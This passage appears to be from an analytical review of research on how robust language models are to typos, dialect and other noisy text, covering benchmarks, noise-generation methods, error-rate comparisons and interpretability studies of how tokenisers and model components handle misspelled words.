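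The task-specific alterations can be drastic. To test programs that label parts of speech, TextFlint changes "There is an apple on the desk" to "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new word is still a noun, but the sentence no longer makes sense. Human raters scored each kind of alteration for plausibility and grammar, and the toolkit uses their scores to indicate how far to trust each result. Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 systems and found that BERT's accuracy fell by more than half on some tasks, but the alterations range from typos to reversed opinions, so that figure does not measure the effect of typos alone.

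Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, used seven of TextFlint's general alterations for a public leaderboard run by Facebook. They defined robustness as the percentage of a model's predictions that stay the same after the text changes, or 100 minus the flip rate. A wrong answer that stays the same therefore counts as robust.

On Dynaboard's leaderboard for sentiment analysis, where models label text as positive, negative or neutral, a baseline that gives every text the same label scored 100 for robustness. DeBERTa, the best model, scored 79.21. On performance, measured by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the baseline scored 35.93 and DeBERTa 76.07. FastText, an older and simpler classifier, scored 53.32 on performance and 65.82 on robustness. Dynaboard's overall score combines performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, with half the weight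 on performance. FastText still finished just below the baseline overall (57.39 against 57.94). Ma and colleagues noted that its extra accuracy did not make up for its sensitivity to altered text.

HELM's formula avoids this problem, since a program that always gives the same answer has a worst-case accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. For two of its tasks, HELM also includes pairs of similar-looking items with different right answers, which such a program would fail. The advantage of Dynaboard's measure is that it doesn't require knowing the right answers. A company could therefore use it on real messages from its users, provided that it also measured accuracy on other data.

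### Reusing errors people made

Researchers who write programs to add errors to text must decide how many errors of each kind to add. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, objected that researchers had been choosing these amounts arbitrarily, and estimated them from real errors instead.

Their sources were grammatical-error-correction corpora, which are collections of texts, mostly by language learners, in which annotators have marked each error and written a correction. These corpora exist to train programs that correct writing. Náplava and colleagues used them in reverse, in three steps:

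1. They counted how often writers in each corpus made eight kinds of error: accents, capitals, spelling, word endings and beginnings, punctuation, spacing, word order, and other common substitutions such as "a" for "the".
2. They measured how unevenly the errors were spread over sentences, since some sentences have none and others have many. The counts and the spread together make up a profile of a group of writers.
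3. To add noise to a clean sentence, their program, KaziText, draws an error rate from that spread and then applies errors in the profile's proportions. Researchers can scale the overall rate up or down.

Annotators had changed 4.7% of words and punctuation marks in essays by native English-speaking students, between 6.6% and 11.7% in three collections by learners of English, 15.6% in Czech web discussions and 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech. Researchers can therefore set the noise level in a test to match a particular group of writers, and it would be a mistake to use one rate for everyone.

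Systems for grammatical analysis, name finding and translation got worse roughly in proportion to the share of words altered, with similar curves for different error profiles. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the distribution of error types. That holds for the mixtures they tested, but their own results show that it does not hold for every individual type of error. Putting a whole text in lower case reduced the F1 of the name-finding systems by more than 30 points in English and Czech, where a capital letter is a strong sign of a name, but by only 9 in German, which capitalises all nouns. HELM's recipe also starts by putting text in lower case, so it is much harsher for some tasks than for others.

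Errors collected from real text make the kinds and rates of noise realistic, but researchers still insert them into sentences whose writers did not make them. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts them as synthetic, including the lists of human misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk had used to test translation systems. Sperduti and Moreo put such lists in their hybrid category and point out that almost any misspelling a program produces could occur naturally. KaziText also requires an annotated corpus for each language, and Náplava and colleagues had corpora only for English, Czech, German and Russian.

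### Training on noise or correcting it first

Náplava and colleagues also used their noise to compare two remedies. They either trained the system on a mixture of clean text and text altered by KaziText, or left the system unchanged and first corrected the input with a separate program.

Correcting the text first and training on noisy text both helped considerably at the error rates of real writers, but both slightly reduced performance on clean text. Correcting first worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names, which have little training data, while training on noise worked better for translation. Náplava and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a system with few examples struggles to learn its task and handle errors at the same time, while a large system with plenty of data can do both and avoids the mistakes of a separate corrector.

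In these experiments, though, the same program made the noise for training and for testing, so training on it had an unfair advantage. A better check used 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into an online translation service, along with manually corrected versions and English translations. The scores are BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

| System | Sentences as typed | Corrected by hand |
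|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with a correction program first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Errors lowered the ordinary system's score by 7.6 points. Training on noise recovered 3.7 of those points and lowered the score on the corrected sentences by only 0.4. The correction program recovered only 0.8 points. So noise training does have an advantage in translation, and training on invented errors can help a system handle real ones.

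These remedies are meant for accidental errors. A program that "corrected" AAE would remove part of the meaning before the system processed the sentence. Sperduti and Moreo found few new methods for handling misspellings since large language models arrived, and suggest that this is likely due to the cost of experimenting with such models.

### Having people write the items again

In the remaining design, people rewrite existing test items. The content and the right answer stay the same, as with noise generated by rules, but people introduce the variation. For dialect, researchers hire speakers to do the rewriting, as Lin and colleagues did for their AAE problems.

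Ravichander and colleagues did the equivalent for typos. Three people retyped 1,190 questions about passages from Wikipedia. They could see the original question, so they knew how to spell the names in it, but not their own typing, so they could not fix their mistakes. About half of the retyped questions (51.6%) differed from the original by at least one character. For comparison, a program gave each word in the same questions a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. The question-answering systems were scored by F1, which here measures the overlap between the system's answer and the right one:

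| | Original | Altered by the program | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words wrong | 0% | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| BiDAF (2017) | 72.0 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| BERT (2018) | 84.7 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 84.4 | 77.0 | 83.4 |

BERT lost 11 points on the program's errors and less than 3 on the typists'. Most of this difference comes from the amount of noise, since BERT's losses per percentage point of wrong words were similar, at 0.46 points for the program and 0.38 for the typists. RoBERTa lost 0.31 and 0.14, so for that model the program's errors seem to have been harder word for word, as well as more numerous. The 25% setting evidently produces many more errors than these three people made.

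Noise generated by programs can also be milder than natural noise. Ravichander and colleagues had a synthetic voice read questions to speech-recognition software, which got 17% of the words wrong. When people read the same questions aloud, it got 31% wrong. BERT scored 77.0 on the synthetic-voice transcripts and 67.1 on the human-voice transcripts.

Rewritten items also have limits. Someone copying a question from the screen will rarely make the errors that come from not knowing a spelling. Someone who cannot see what they are typing will leave in slips that most people would fix, though a person typing in a hurry might not. A dialect speaker who rewrites a Standard English problem may stay close to its wording. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their translation tests, which used professional translations of English questions, but they accepted it to keep the content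 the same across languages.

These tests usually have few writers, too. When four people with different accents read the same 100 questions aloud, the systems' scores varied considerably between voices. Individual typists and dialect speakers also vary, so a test written by only a few people may be easier or harder than one written by others from the same community.

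## How much did typos hurt the models of 2017 to 2021?

In most typo tests from 2017 to 2021, models lost much more than the roughly three points that BERT lost on Ravichander and colleagues' retyped questions.

In a 2007 study described by Sperduti and Moreo, Agarwal and colleagues misspelled up to 40% of the words in news stories and newsgroup posts. The classifiers of the time still sorted the texts by topic better than expected. An article about ice hockey contains many clues to its subject, so a classifier can miss some of them and still identify the topic. A translation system needs nearly every word, and a study of translation drew researchers' attention to typos.

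### Translation in 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three translation systems, all trained on clean text, on transcripts of TED talks. One system, char2char, reads text letter by letter, Nematus reads subword pieces, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from its letters.

Their program made four kinds of synthetic noise. It swapped two neighbouring letters inside a word (noise → nosie), shuffled all the letters except the first and last (nisoe), shuffled all the letters (iones), or replaced one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard (noide). The first two changes were applied to every word of four or more letters, and the other two to every word.

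For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected lists of real misspellings. The French list came from Wikipedia's edit history, the Czech list from essays by learners, and the German list from both kinds of source. The program then replaced every word on the list with one of its misspellings. The German list covered only 1,344 words, but that was enough to alter 40% of the words in the test. These are the BLEU scores for translation from German to English:

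| German text | charCNN | char2char | Nematus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Natural errors | 14.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Two letters swapped | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| One wrong key per word | 6.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| All letters shuffled | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The natural errors look milder than the keyboard typos, but they altered only 40% of the words. charCNN lost 0.52 points for each percent of words with a natural error and 0.28 for each percent with a wrong key. (That comparison is rough, since a score near zero has little left to lose.)

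People handle scrambled text much better than these models did. Belinkov and Bisk used a German version of an internet meme claiming that readers need only the first and last letters of a word in place. A German speaker who didn't know the meme translated the scrambled text without trouble, while charCNN's translation included the phrase "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

### Spell-checking and training on noise

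Belinkov and Bisk tried both remedies that Náplava and colleagues later compared. To test correction, they ran the talks through Google Translate twice, once with the natural errors left in and once after accepting the first suggestion of Google's spell-checker for each mistake it found.

| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | Errors, then spell-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
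| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, and it made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many grammatical forms, so the spell-checker often suggested many corrections, and the first was often the wrong form. Spell-checking works better when there are fewer errors. On the questions that people had retyped for Ravichander and colleagues, an ordinary spell-checker recovered 1.4 of the 2.8 points that BERT had lost.

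Belinkov and Bisk also trained new versions of charCNN on noisy text. The German results show how little one kind of noise prepared the system for another:

| Trained on | Clean test | All letters shuffled | One wrong key per word | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Shuffled letters | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Wrong keys | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
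| Natural errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on wrong-key typos almost completely solved the problem of wrong-key typos but did not help with natural errors. Only systems trained on natural errors could translate them, and their results are probably too optimistic because the program used the same list of misspellings for the training and test text. A system could learn that "Babysiter" means "Babysitter" without learning anything about misspellings in general. The score on clean text was low because the program had replaced every listed word in the training text, so the system rarely saw those words spelled correctly.

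*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reported a more hopeful result. Training on a mixture of deleted, inserted, substituted and swapped letters regained between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the points lost to natural errors, and changed scores on clean text by less than a point. Deletion helped most by far. That fits Belinkov and Bisk's reading of about 40 of their natural German errors, of which 32% were missing letters and 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Tud" for "Tut". None of their four programs removed a letter, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The mixture had no significant effect on translations of real Reddit comments, though, perhaps because misspelled words are only one of the things that make such comments hard to translate.

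### BERT in 2020

BERT had already set records on many language tests when *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) tested it on film reviews with typos. BERT had to decide whether a sentence from a review was positive or negative, and it got 92.9% of the sentences without typos right.

To find the words that mattered most to BERT, Sun and colleagues computed gradients, which estimate how strongly a small change to each word would affect the model's error. They put typos in the word with the largest gradient, the word with the smallest, or a word chosen at random, and repeated this up to ten times per sentence.

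| Typos per sentence | Most important words | Least important words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

One typo in an important word lowered BERT's score by more than 20 points, while ten typos in unimportant words lowered it by 9. Ravichander and colleagues later found the same pattern in question answering with a cruder method. Misspelling all the nouns and adjectives in a question lowered BERT's score by 11.7 points, compared with 6.7 for all the small grammatical words.

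With seven or more typos, random placement did more damage than targeted placement. Sun and colleagues explain that by then the most important words already contain typos. The targeting program adds further typos only to those words, so accuracy stays at 53.0%, while random placement still reaches intact words.

That explains why the random typos overtake the targeted ones, but not how accuracy could fall to 39%, since guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. Accuracy falls below that only if the typos push the model towards the wrong answer, which the program's search does. For each word it picks, it tries a set of possible typos. If one of them makes BERT answer wrongly, the program stops and counts the sentence as a failure. Otherwise it keeps the typo that came closest and picks another word. Sun and colleagues describe this procedure for words chosen by gradient,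 but the scores below 50% strongly suggest that they used it for random words too.

The fall from 92.9% to 86.1% is therefore a worst-case result, because the word was chosen at random but the typo was the most harmful of many possible slips in that word. A single careless slip would do less harm on average. The question-answering results also suggest that typos do more damage when they are chosen for harm. When Sun and colleagues put one "random" typo in each question, BERT's F1 fell from 88.2 to 60.5. It fell by only 11 points when Ravichander and colleagues' program misspelled more words in questions from the same collection without searching for harmful typos.

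Older classifiers built on word vectors started lower than BERT, at about 85%, but still scored about 79% after one targeted typo, compared with 70% for BERT. However, Sun and colleagues chose those typos for the harm they did to BERT, so the older classifiers had an easier test. The researchers also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With five typos in each sentence, people noticed something wrong in about 19 sentences out of 100 when the typos were in words important to BERT, and in 41 when they were in unimportant ones. The unimportant words are often very common, like "it", and a misspelling of a common word stands out. People overlooked many of the typos that mislead BERT, but the test did not measure whether they understood the reviews.

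### Four models and five tasks in 2021

Moradi and Samwald dropped the search for harmful typos. Their program made simple changes to random words, and they tested four models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet (a 2019 relative of BERT) and ELMo (a 2018 model that builds its representation of each word from letters). The changes were an inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated letter, altered capitals, and a common misspelling from Wikipedia's list. This table gives the average loss in points over all seven, with at most one change per text:

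| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging opinions in film reviews | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Finding names in news stories | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Choosing the sentence that answers a question | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The largest and smallest single losses were both in question classification. RoBERTa fell from 93.1 to 60.5 with common misspellings, and ELMo fell from 84.8 to 80.8 with altered capitals. BERT lost only 1.1 points when a word was repeated by mistake.

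In every task, ELMo scored lowest on clean text but lost the least to typos, probably because it takes letters as input and the other models take subword pieces. It sometimes overtook them as a result. With one extra letter in a question, ELMo scored 80.4 and the other three models scored between 77.4 and 79.2. In finding names, ELMo still scored lowest.

The losses Moradi and Samwald report from common misspellings are suspiciously large. In several tasks they are about twice the losses from other changes, and BERT lost 23 points when choosing answers. Ravichander and colleagues also put misspellings from Wikipedia's list into questions, and BERT lost 6.1 points. Two differences between the tests could matter: Ravichander and colleagues kept only misspellings that looked like keyboard slips, and they fine-tuned BERT on about 90,000 questions, while Moradi and Samwald used 2,117. Models fine-tuned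 on little data may be more sensitive to misspellings, but neither study tested that.

### How often do people mistype?

An objection to all of this is that nobody writes the way these programs do. Measurements of real typing support it.

The largest set of measurements comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), in which 168,960 volunteers each copied 15 English sentences on physical keyboards, as quickly and accurately as possible. They left 1.17% of characters wrong on average, and 90% of them left fewer than 2.66% wrong. They fixed most of their mistakes, and about 6% of their keypresses were on Backspace or Delete. Wrong letters were about twice as common as missing or extra ones, so the keyboard typos in these tests are at least a realistic kind of error.

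To compare this with the tests, the error rate per character has to become a rate per word. If a word takes five characters including its space, and errors fall independently, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.0117)^5 \approx 5.7\%$$

of words contain an error. For someone at 2.66%, the figure is 12.6%. Real errors tend to come in clusters, which would make both figures a little lower.

| Source of errors | Share of words with an error |
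|---|---|
| Translation test of 2017, wrong keys | 100% |
| Translation test of 2017, natural errors in German | 40% |
| Film reviews of 2020, one to ten typos | roughly 5% to 50% |
| Sorting questions in 2021, one to four changes | roughly 10% to 40% |
| Question answering in 2021, program | 24% |
| Question answering in 2021, people who couldn't fix their slips | 7.4% |
| Average volunteer copying sentences | about 6% |

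(The film-review and question-sorting rows assume sentences of about 20 words and questions of about ten.)

The objection is plainly right about the translation test and about sentences with ten typos. It is weaker for a single typo in a short question, which is close to what people really type. Even there the tests exaggerate the average loss, because the programs were meant to put a typo in every question, while only about half of the retyped questions contained one. If half of real questions contain no typo, BERT's loss of 15.8 points in sorting questions becomes about 8. That is still a serious loss, and the average loss on questions that do contain a typo remains 15.8 points.

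The heavy tests can also be scaled down to estimate the effect of lighter noise. If losses are roughly proportional to the share of altered words, as Náplava and colleagues found, German natural errors in 6% of words would lower charCNN's score by about 3 BLEU points, compared with 21 in the heavy test. This estimate is probably too low for real users. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, the first change caused most of the loss, so a proportional rule understates the effect of light noise.

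Average error rates are also a poor guide to the people who mistype most. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers came from a website for practising typing, most were young, and 72% had taken a typing course. The slowest tenth left two and a half times as many errors as the fastest tenth. The volunteers copied sentences, which removes the errors that come from not knowing a spelling. People also leave about twice as many errors on a phone as on a physical keyboard. Language learners make more errors too, as Náplava and colleagues found in annotated essays.

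A test with too many typos can still show which model is more robust, even if it greatly overstates how many correct answers a typical user would lose. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on Ravichander and colleagues' clean questions, but RoBERTa did better on every kind of noisy question, natural or synthetic. All four of their models ranked in the same order each time.

Researchers have continued to test newer models on artificial typos. In 2025, human raters found text from Zhao and colleagues' typo program less natural as the share of altered words rose from 10% to 40% and 70%. The 2026 tests in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, which produced phrases like "edtimates the vapue of a real state in rhe canton". Some researchers have gone back to real errors. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025)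 uses 9,370 English, 15,000 German and 8,200 Spanish typos found by searching 320,000 Wikipedia pages. These errors are realistic, but researchers still have to decide how many to put in a sentence.

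## Why does one wrong letter confuse a language model?

BERT's tokeniser looks each word up in a fixed list of about 30,000 whole words and fragments, and gives BERT the numbers of the matching entries instead of the letters. Each number stands for a vector that BERT learned in pretraining. The list contains few misspellings, so a typo usually changes the numbers BERT receives, and their vectors may be unrelated to the intended word.

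### Cutting up a misspelled word

BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, splits a word by taking the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then doing the same with the rest until it reaches the end. Entries for fragments that continue a word start with two hash signs.

Take "natuee", a misspelling of "nature". The list has no entry for "natuee", "natue" or "natu", but it does have "nat", so WordPiece cuts there. Of the remaining "uee", the longest match is "##ue", which leaves "##e". The examples in this table come from Sun and colleagues (the first row) and from Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*:

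| Intended word | Its pieces | Typed | Pieces of the typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| robustness | robust, ##ness | robustnesss | robust, ##ness, ##s |
| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| and | and | abd | abd |

The extra "s" in the first row does little harm because BERT still receives both original pieces. In the second row, BERT no longer receives "nature". It has a vector for "nat", but Kumar and colleagues point out that this word means a supporter of political independence. In the last row, the typo is itself in BERT's vocabulary, so the number of pieces does not change.

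This fits Sun and colleagues' results on film reviews, where an inserted letter did the least damage of the typos they tried and a wrong key did the most. They explain that an insertion such as "applee" often changes the pieces very little. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that store more words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise than those that use smaller pieces, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination.

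### An attempt to pin the blame on the tokeniser

Kumar and colleagues were building a WhatsApp chat system to screen applicants for blue-collar jobs, many of whom made typos on their phones. To find out how BERT would cope, they replaced between 2.5% and 22.5% of the characters in three datasets with characters from neighbouring keys. They did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so BERT met typos in fine-tuning as well. The first two columns give F1 scores for telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the third is the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, all multiplied by 100:

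| Characters altered | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 89 | 89 |
| 2.5% | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| 5% | 79 | 80 | 75 |
| 10% | 62 | 70 | 65 |
| 15% | 51 | 60 | 40 |
| 22.5% | 41 | 49 | 31 |

Only the 2.5% row resembles real typing. It puts a typo in about one in eight five-letter words, close to the rate of the least accurate tenth of Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers. BERT lost 3 to 8 points at that level, even though it had been trained on typos.

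Kumar and colleagues then replaced WordPiece with two other tokenisers and tested them on the sentence-similarity task. One split text only at spaces, and the other split words into chunks of up to six letters. Both did worse than WordPiece at every noise level. With 20% of characters altered, WordPiece scored 39, the space-based tokeniser 22 and the six-letter one 25.

They concluded that WordPiece's handling of misspelled words causes BERT's losses, but swapping the tokeniser can't establish that. They did not retrain BERT, so it had no vectors for many of the pieces the new tokenisers produced and received a general "unknown" marker instead. BERT scored only 69 and 73 on clean text with the two replacements, against 89 with WordPiece. From these clean scores, 20% noise lowered performance by a similar amount with each tokeniser, 50 points with WordPiece, 47 with the space-based one and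 48 with the six-letter one. The experiment shows that BERT depends on the tokeniser it was pretrained with. A fair test of the tokeniser would need to compare models pretrained with different ways of splitting text.

### Putting the pieces back together

Tokenisers also split many correctly spelled words, so splitting alone cannot explain why a typo confuses a model. For example, BERT receives "communicates" as "communicate" and "##s" and still processes it well enough. The question is how a model recovers a word from its pieces, and why this works for some sets of pieces and fails for others.

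BERT and its successors process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information at each position separately. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word, mostly in the early to middle layers. For 23% of the words with several pieces, however, the study could never recover the word from the model's internal state at the last piece.

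Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the same process in GPT-2 by calculating, from its weights alone, which earlier pieces its first layer would attend to most. For the piece "iens", two of the heads ranked "sap" first, which makes "sapiens". For "tarian", one ranked "Liber" first. The weights also favour nearby pieces. GPT-2 presumably learned these pairings from words common in its training data, and a one-off typo produces pairings that were rare or absent there.

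Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, then compared the model's internal state at the last piece, in its late layers, with its state for the whole word. On their scale, 1 means that the two states point in the same direction.

When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same next words as for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet", even though this split kept a meaningful part of the word intact.

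To find which parts of the model do the combining, Busigin and Pinter built thousands of pairs of split words in which one word recovered well and the other badly:

| Pair | Recovers well | Recovers badly |
|---|---|---|
| Same last piece | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| Same first piece | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

They copied the output of one component from the good run into the bad run and measured how far the model's state moved towards the good word. For pairs with the same last piece, copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, it closed only 1%, while copying that layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the first piece to the position of the last one, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece. As a check, they copied the attention output between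 ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to assemble, and this closed only 6% of the gap.

When Busigin and Pinter switched off the second layer's feed-forward output at a word's last piece, the average similarity for well-recovered words fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Switching off the feed-forward output of any layer after the fourth made almost no difference. Words split into more pieces need more layers, about six for a word in six pieces. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested.

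These experiments used only correctly spelled words, though. A typo produces unusual pieces and also changes the letters, so "nat", "ue" and "e" do not spell "nature" however well the model combines them.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, designed an experiment that separates those two effects. Models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept the definitions that it answered correctly with the most confidence, and made three versions of each:

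- Clean: "a young swan".
- Typo: a random letter or digit inserted into the most important word, as in "a youneg swan", which the tokeniser cuts into "a", "you", "neg" and "swan".
- Split: correct spelling with as many pieces as the typo version, as in "a", "y", "oung" and "swan".

A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward network. Tsuji and colleagues scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the typo version than on either of the other two, and named the top 0.5% "typo neurons". The comparison with the split version excludes neurons that respond only to a word being split into pieces. All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Google's Gemma 2 models also had many in the earliest layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last ones.

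Researchers measured how widely each attention head spread its attention over the text, and picked the 1.5% of heads whose spread changed most when the text contained a typo. These "typo heads" mostly attended more widely when there was a typo, which suggests that the models use the surrounding sentence to work out the intended word.

They then switched off the typo neurons or typo heads, and for comparison the same number chosen at random. In this table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of correct answers on clean definitions and the second is the percentage with one typo:

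| Switched off | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 / 86 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 95 |
| Random neurons | 98 / 87 | 99 / 96 | 98 / 94 |
| Typo neurons | 84 / 73 | 93 / 90 | 96 / 91 |
| Random heads | 87 / 80 | 80 / 76 | 35 / 33 |
| Typo heads | 81 / 75 | 89 / 81 | 69 / 67 |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered scores more than switching off random ones, but it hurt performance on clean text at least as much as on text with typos. In the smallest model, the score fell by 16 points on clean definitions and by 13 on definitions with typos. If these neurons mainly repaired typos, switching them off should have widened the gap between clean and misspelled text, but the gap didn't widen in any of the three models. The test is slightly biased because the intact models answered every clean definition correctly, so those scores could only fall. Tsuji and colleagues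 also conclude that the neurons help with grammar and word forms in general.

The evidence for typo heads is weaker. In the two larger models, random heads were more important than typo heads. The researchers ran each experiment once, and the 22 random heads in the largest model may have included a few essential ones. They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a neuron that helps to fix a typo from one that the typo disrupts.

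### How much does letter order matter?

A model may misread a garbled word because the word no longer contains enough information to identify it. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) examined this possibility in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, using scrambled words like those in the meme that Belinkov and Bisk had used. They kept each word's first and last letters and put the letters between them in alphabetical order, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". Under this rule, "form" and "from" become the same string.

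Few English words share their scrambled form with another word. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words do. Context usually shows which word the writer meant. When the researchers removed these words from 2.5 million sentences and asked BERT to choose between the candidates, it was right 96.6% of the time, though it did badly on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre". Even when they put the letters of every word in alphabetical order, BERT chose correctly 97% of the time.

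Sperduti and Moreo also pretrained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and one on scrambled Wikipedia text, and tested both on a standard set of language tasks. The model trained on ordinary text averaged 71.2, and the one trained on scrambled text averaged 67.5, rising to 70.9 with four times as much training. A third model, trained on text with all the letters in alphabetical order, stayed at about 69.4 however long they trained it.

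The order of a word's inner letters carries little that a model cannot get from the rest of the sentence. This does not mean that ordinary models can read scrambled text, because the procedure scrambles a word the same way every time. "Embedding" always becomes "ebddeimng", which the model can learn as a new word from thousands of examples. Real typos spread a word over many spellings, most of which the model has seldom seen.

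### Models that read bytes

If the tokeniser causes the trouble, a model without one should do better. Byte-level models read text as bytes, so "landlrod" differs from "landlord" in only two of eight bytes.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports a small experiment halfway between the two designs. Two 124-million-parameter models used the same tokeniser, so typos split words into the same pieces for both. In one model, each piece's vector depended on its bytes, so pieces with similar spelling had similar vectors. Over 110 pairs of prompts, that model's predictions changed less when the prompt contained typos. This suggests that the problem comes partly from the vectors, which normally contain no direct information about spelling, as well as from where the tokeniser splits words.

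Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, made a larger comparison. They changed mT5, Google's multilingual subword model, so that it read bytes, and kept the number of parameters the same. (They also changed the pretraining task slightly and gave more of the layers to the part that reads the input, so the tokeniser is not quite the only difference.) They fine-tuned both models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested them on five kinds of synthetic noise. On clean text mT5 scored 81.1 and ByT5 79.7. The table shows how many points each model lost:

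| Noise | mT5, noise unseen | ByT5, noise unseen | mT5, fine-tuned on noise | ByT5, fine-tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of letters missing | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 20% of letters repeated | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| C A P I T A L S with spaces | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| All capitals | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| RaNDom capitals | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

ByT5 lost less than mT5 in every comparison. Its advantage was largest with capitals, where a subword tokeniser breaks up words even though their spelling is intact. It was much smaller with missing letters, the only row that resembles ordinary typos. There ByT5 lost 62% as much as mT5 on unseen noise, and 80% as much after both were trained on it. Reading bytes avoids the damage the tokeniser adds, but it cannot restore a missing letter.

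ByT5 is also slower than mT5 because a text has about four times as many bytes as subword pieces. Its pretraining took about a third longer, and in this task the trained model processed 6 to 10 times fewer examples per second.

In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed to process text as bytes by grouping the bytes. A small model predicts the text byte by byte, and a new group begins wherever the next byte is hard to predict. The large model processes one group at a time. The groups are about as long as subword pieces, but they don't come from a fixed list, and the system can still use the bytes inside them.

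The researchers at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind and an equivalent one with the Llama 3 tokeniser on the same data. They also tested Llama 3.1, a subword model of the same size trained on 16 times as much text. In one test, HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The researchers added the same five kinds of noise that Xue and colleagues had used, with slightly different settings. In another test, CUTE, the model has to carry out operations on letters and words, such as swapping two letters in "that".

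| Test | Llama 3 tokeniser, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data | Byte Latent Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, clean | 79.1 | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag, average with noise | 56.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| HellaSwag, missing letters | 53.8 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| CUTE, average | 27.5 | 20.0 | 54.1 |
| CUTE, spelling out a word | 1.1 | not given | 99.9 |

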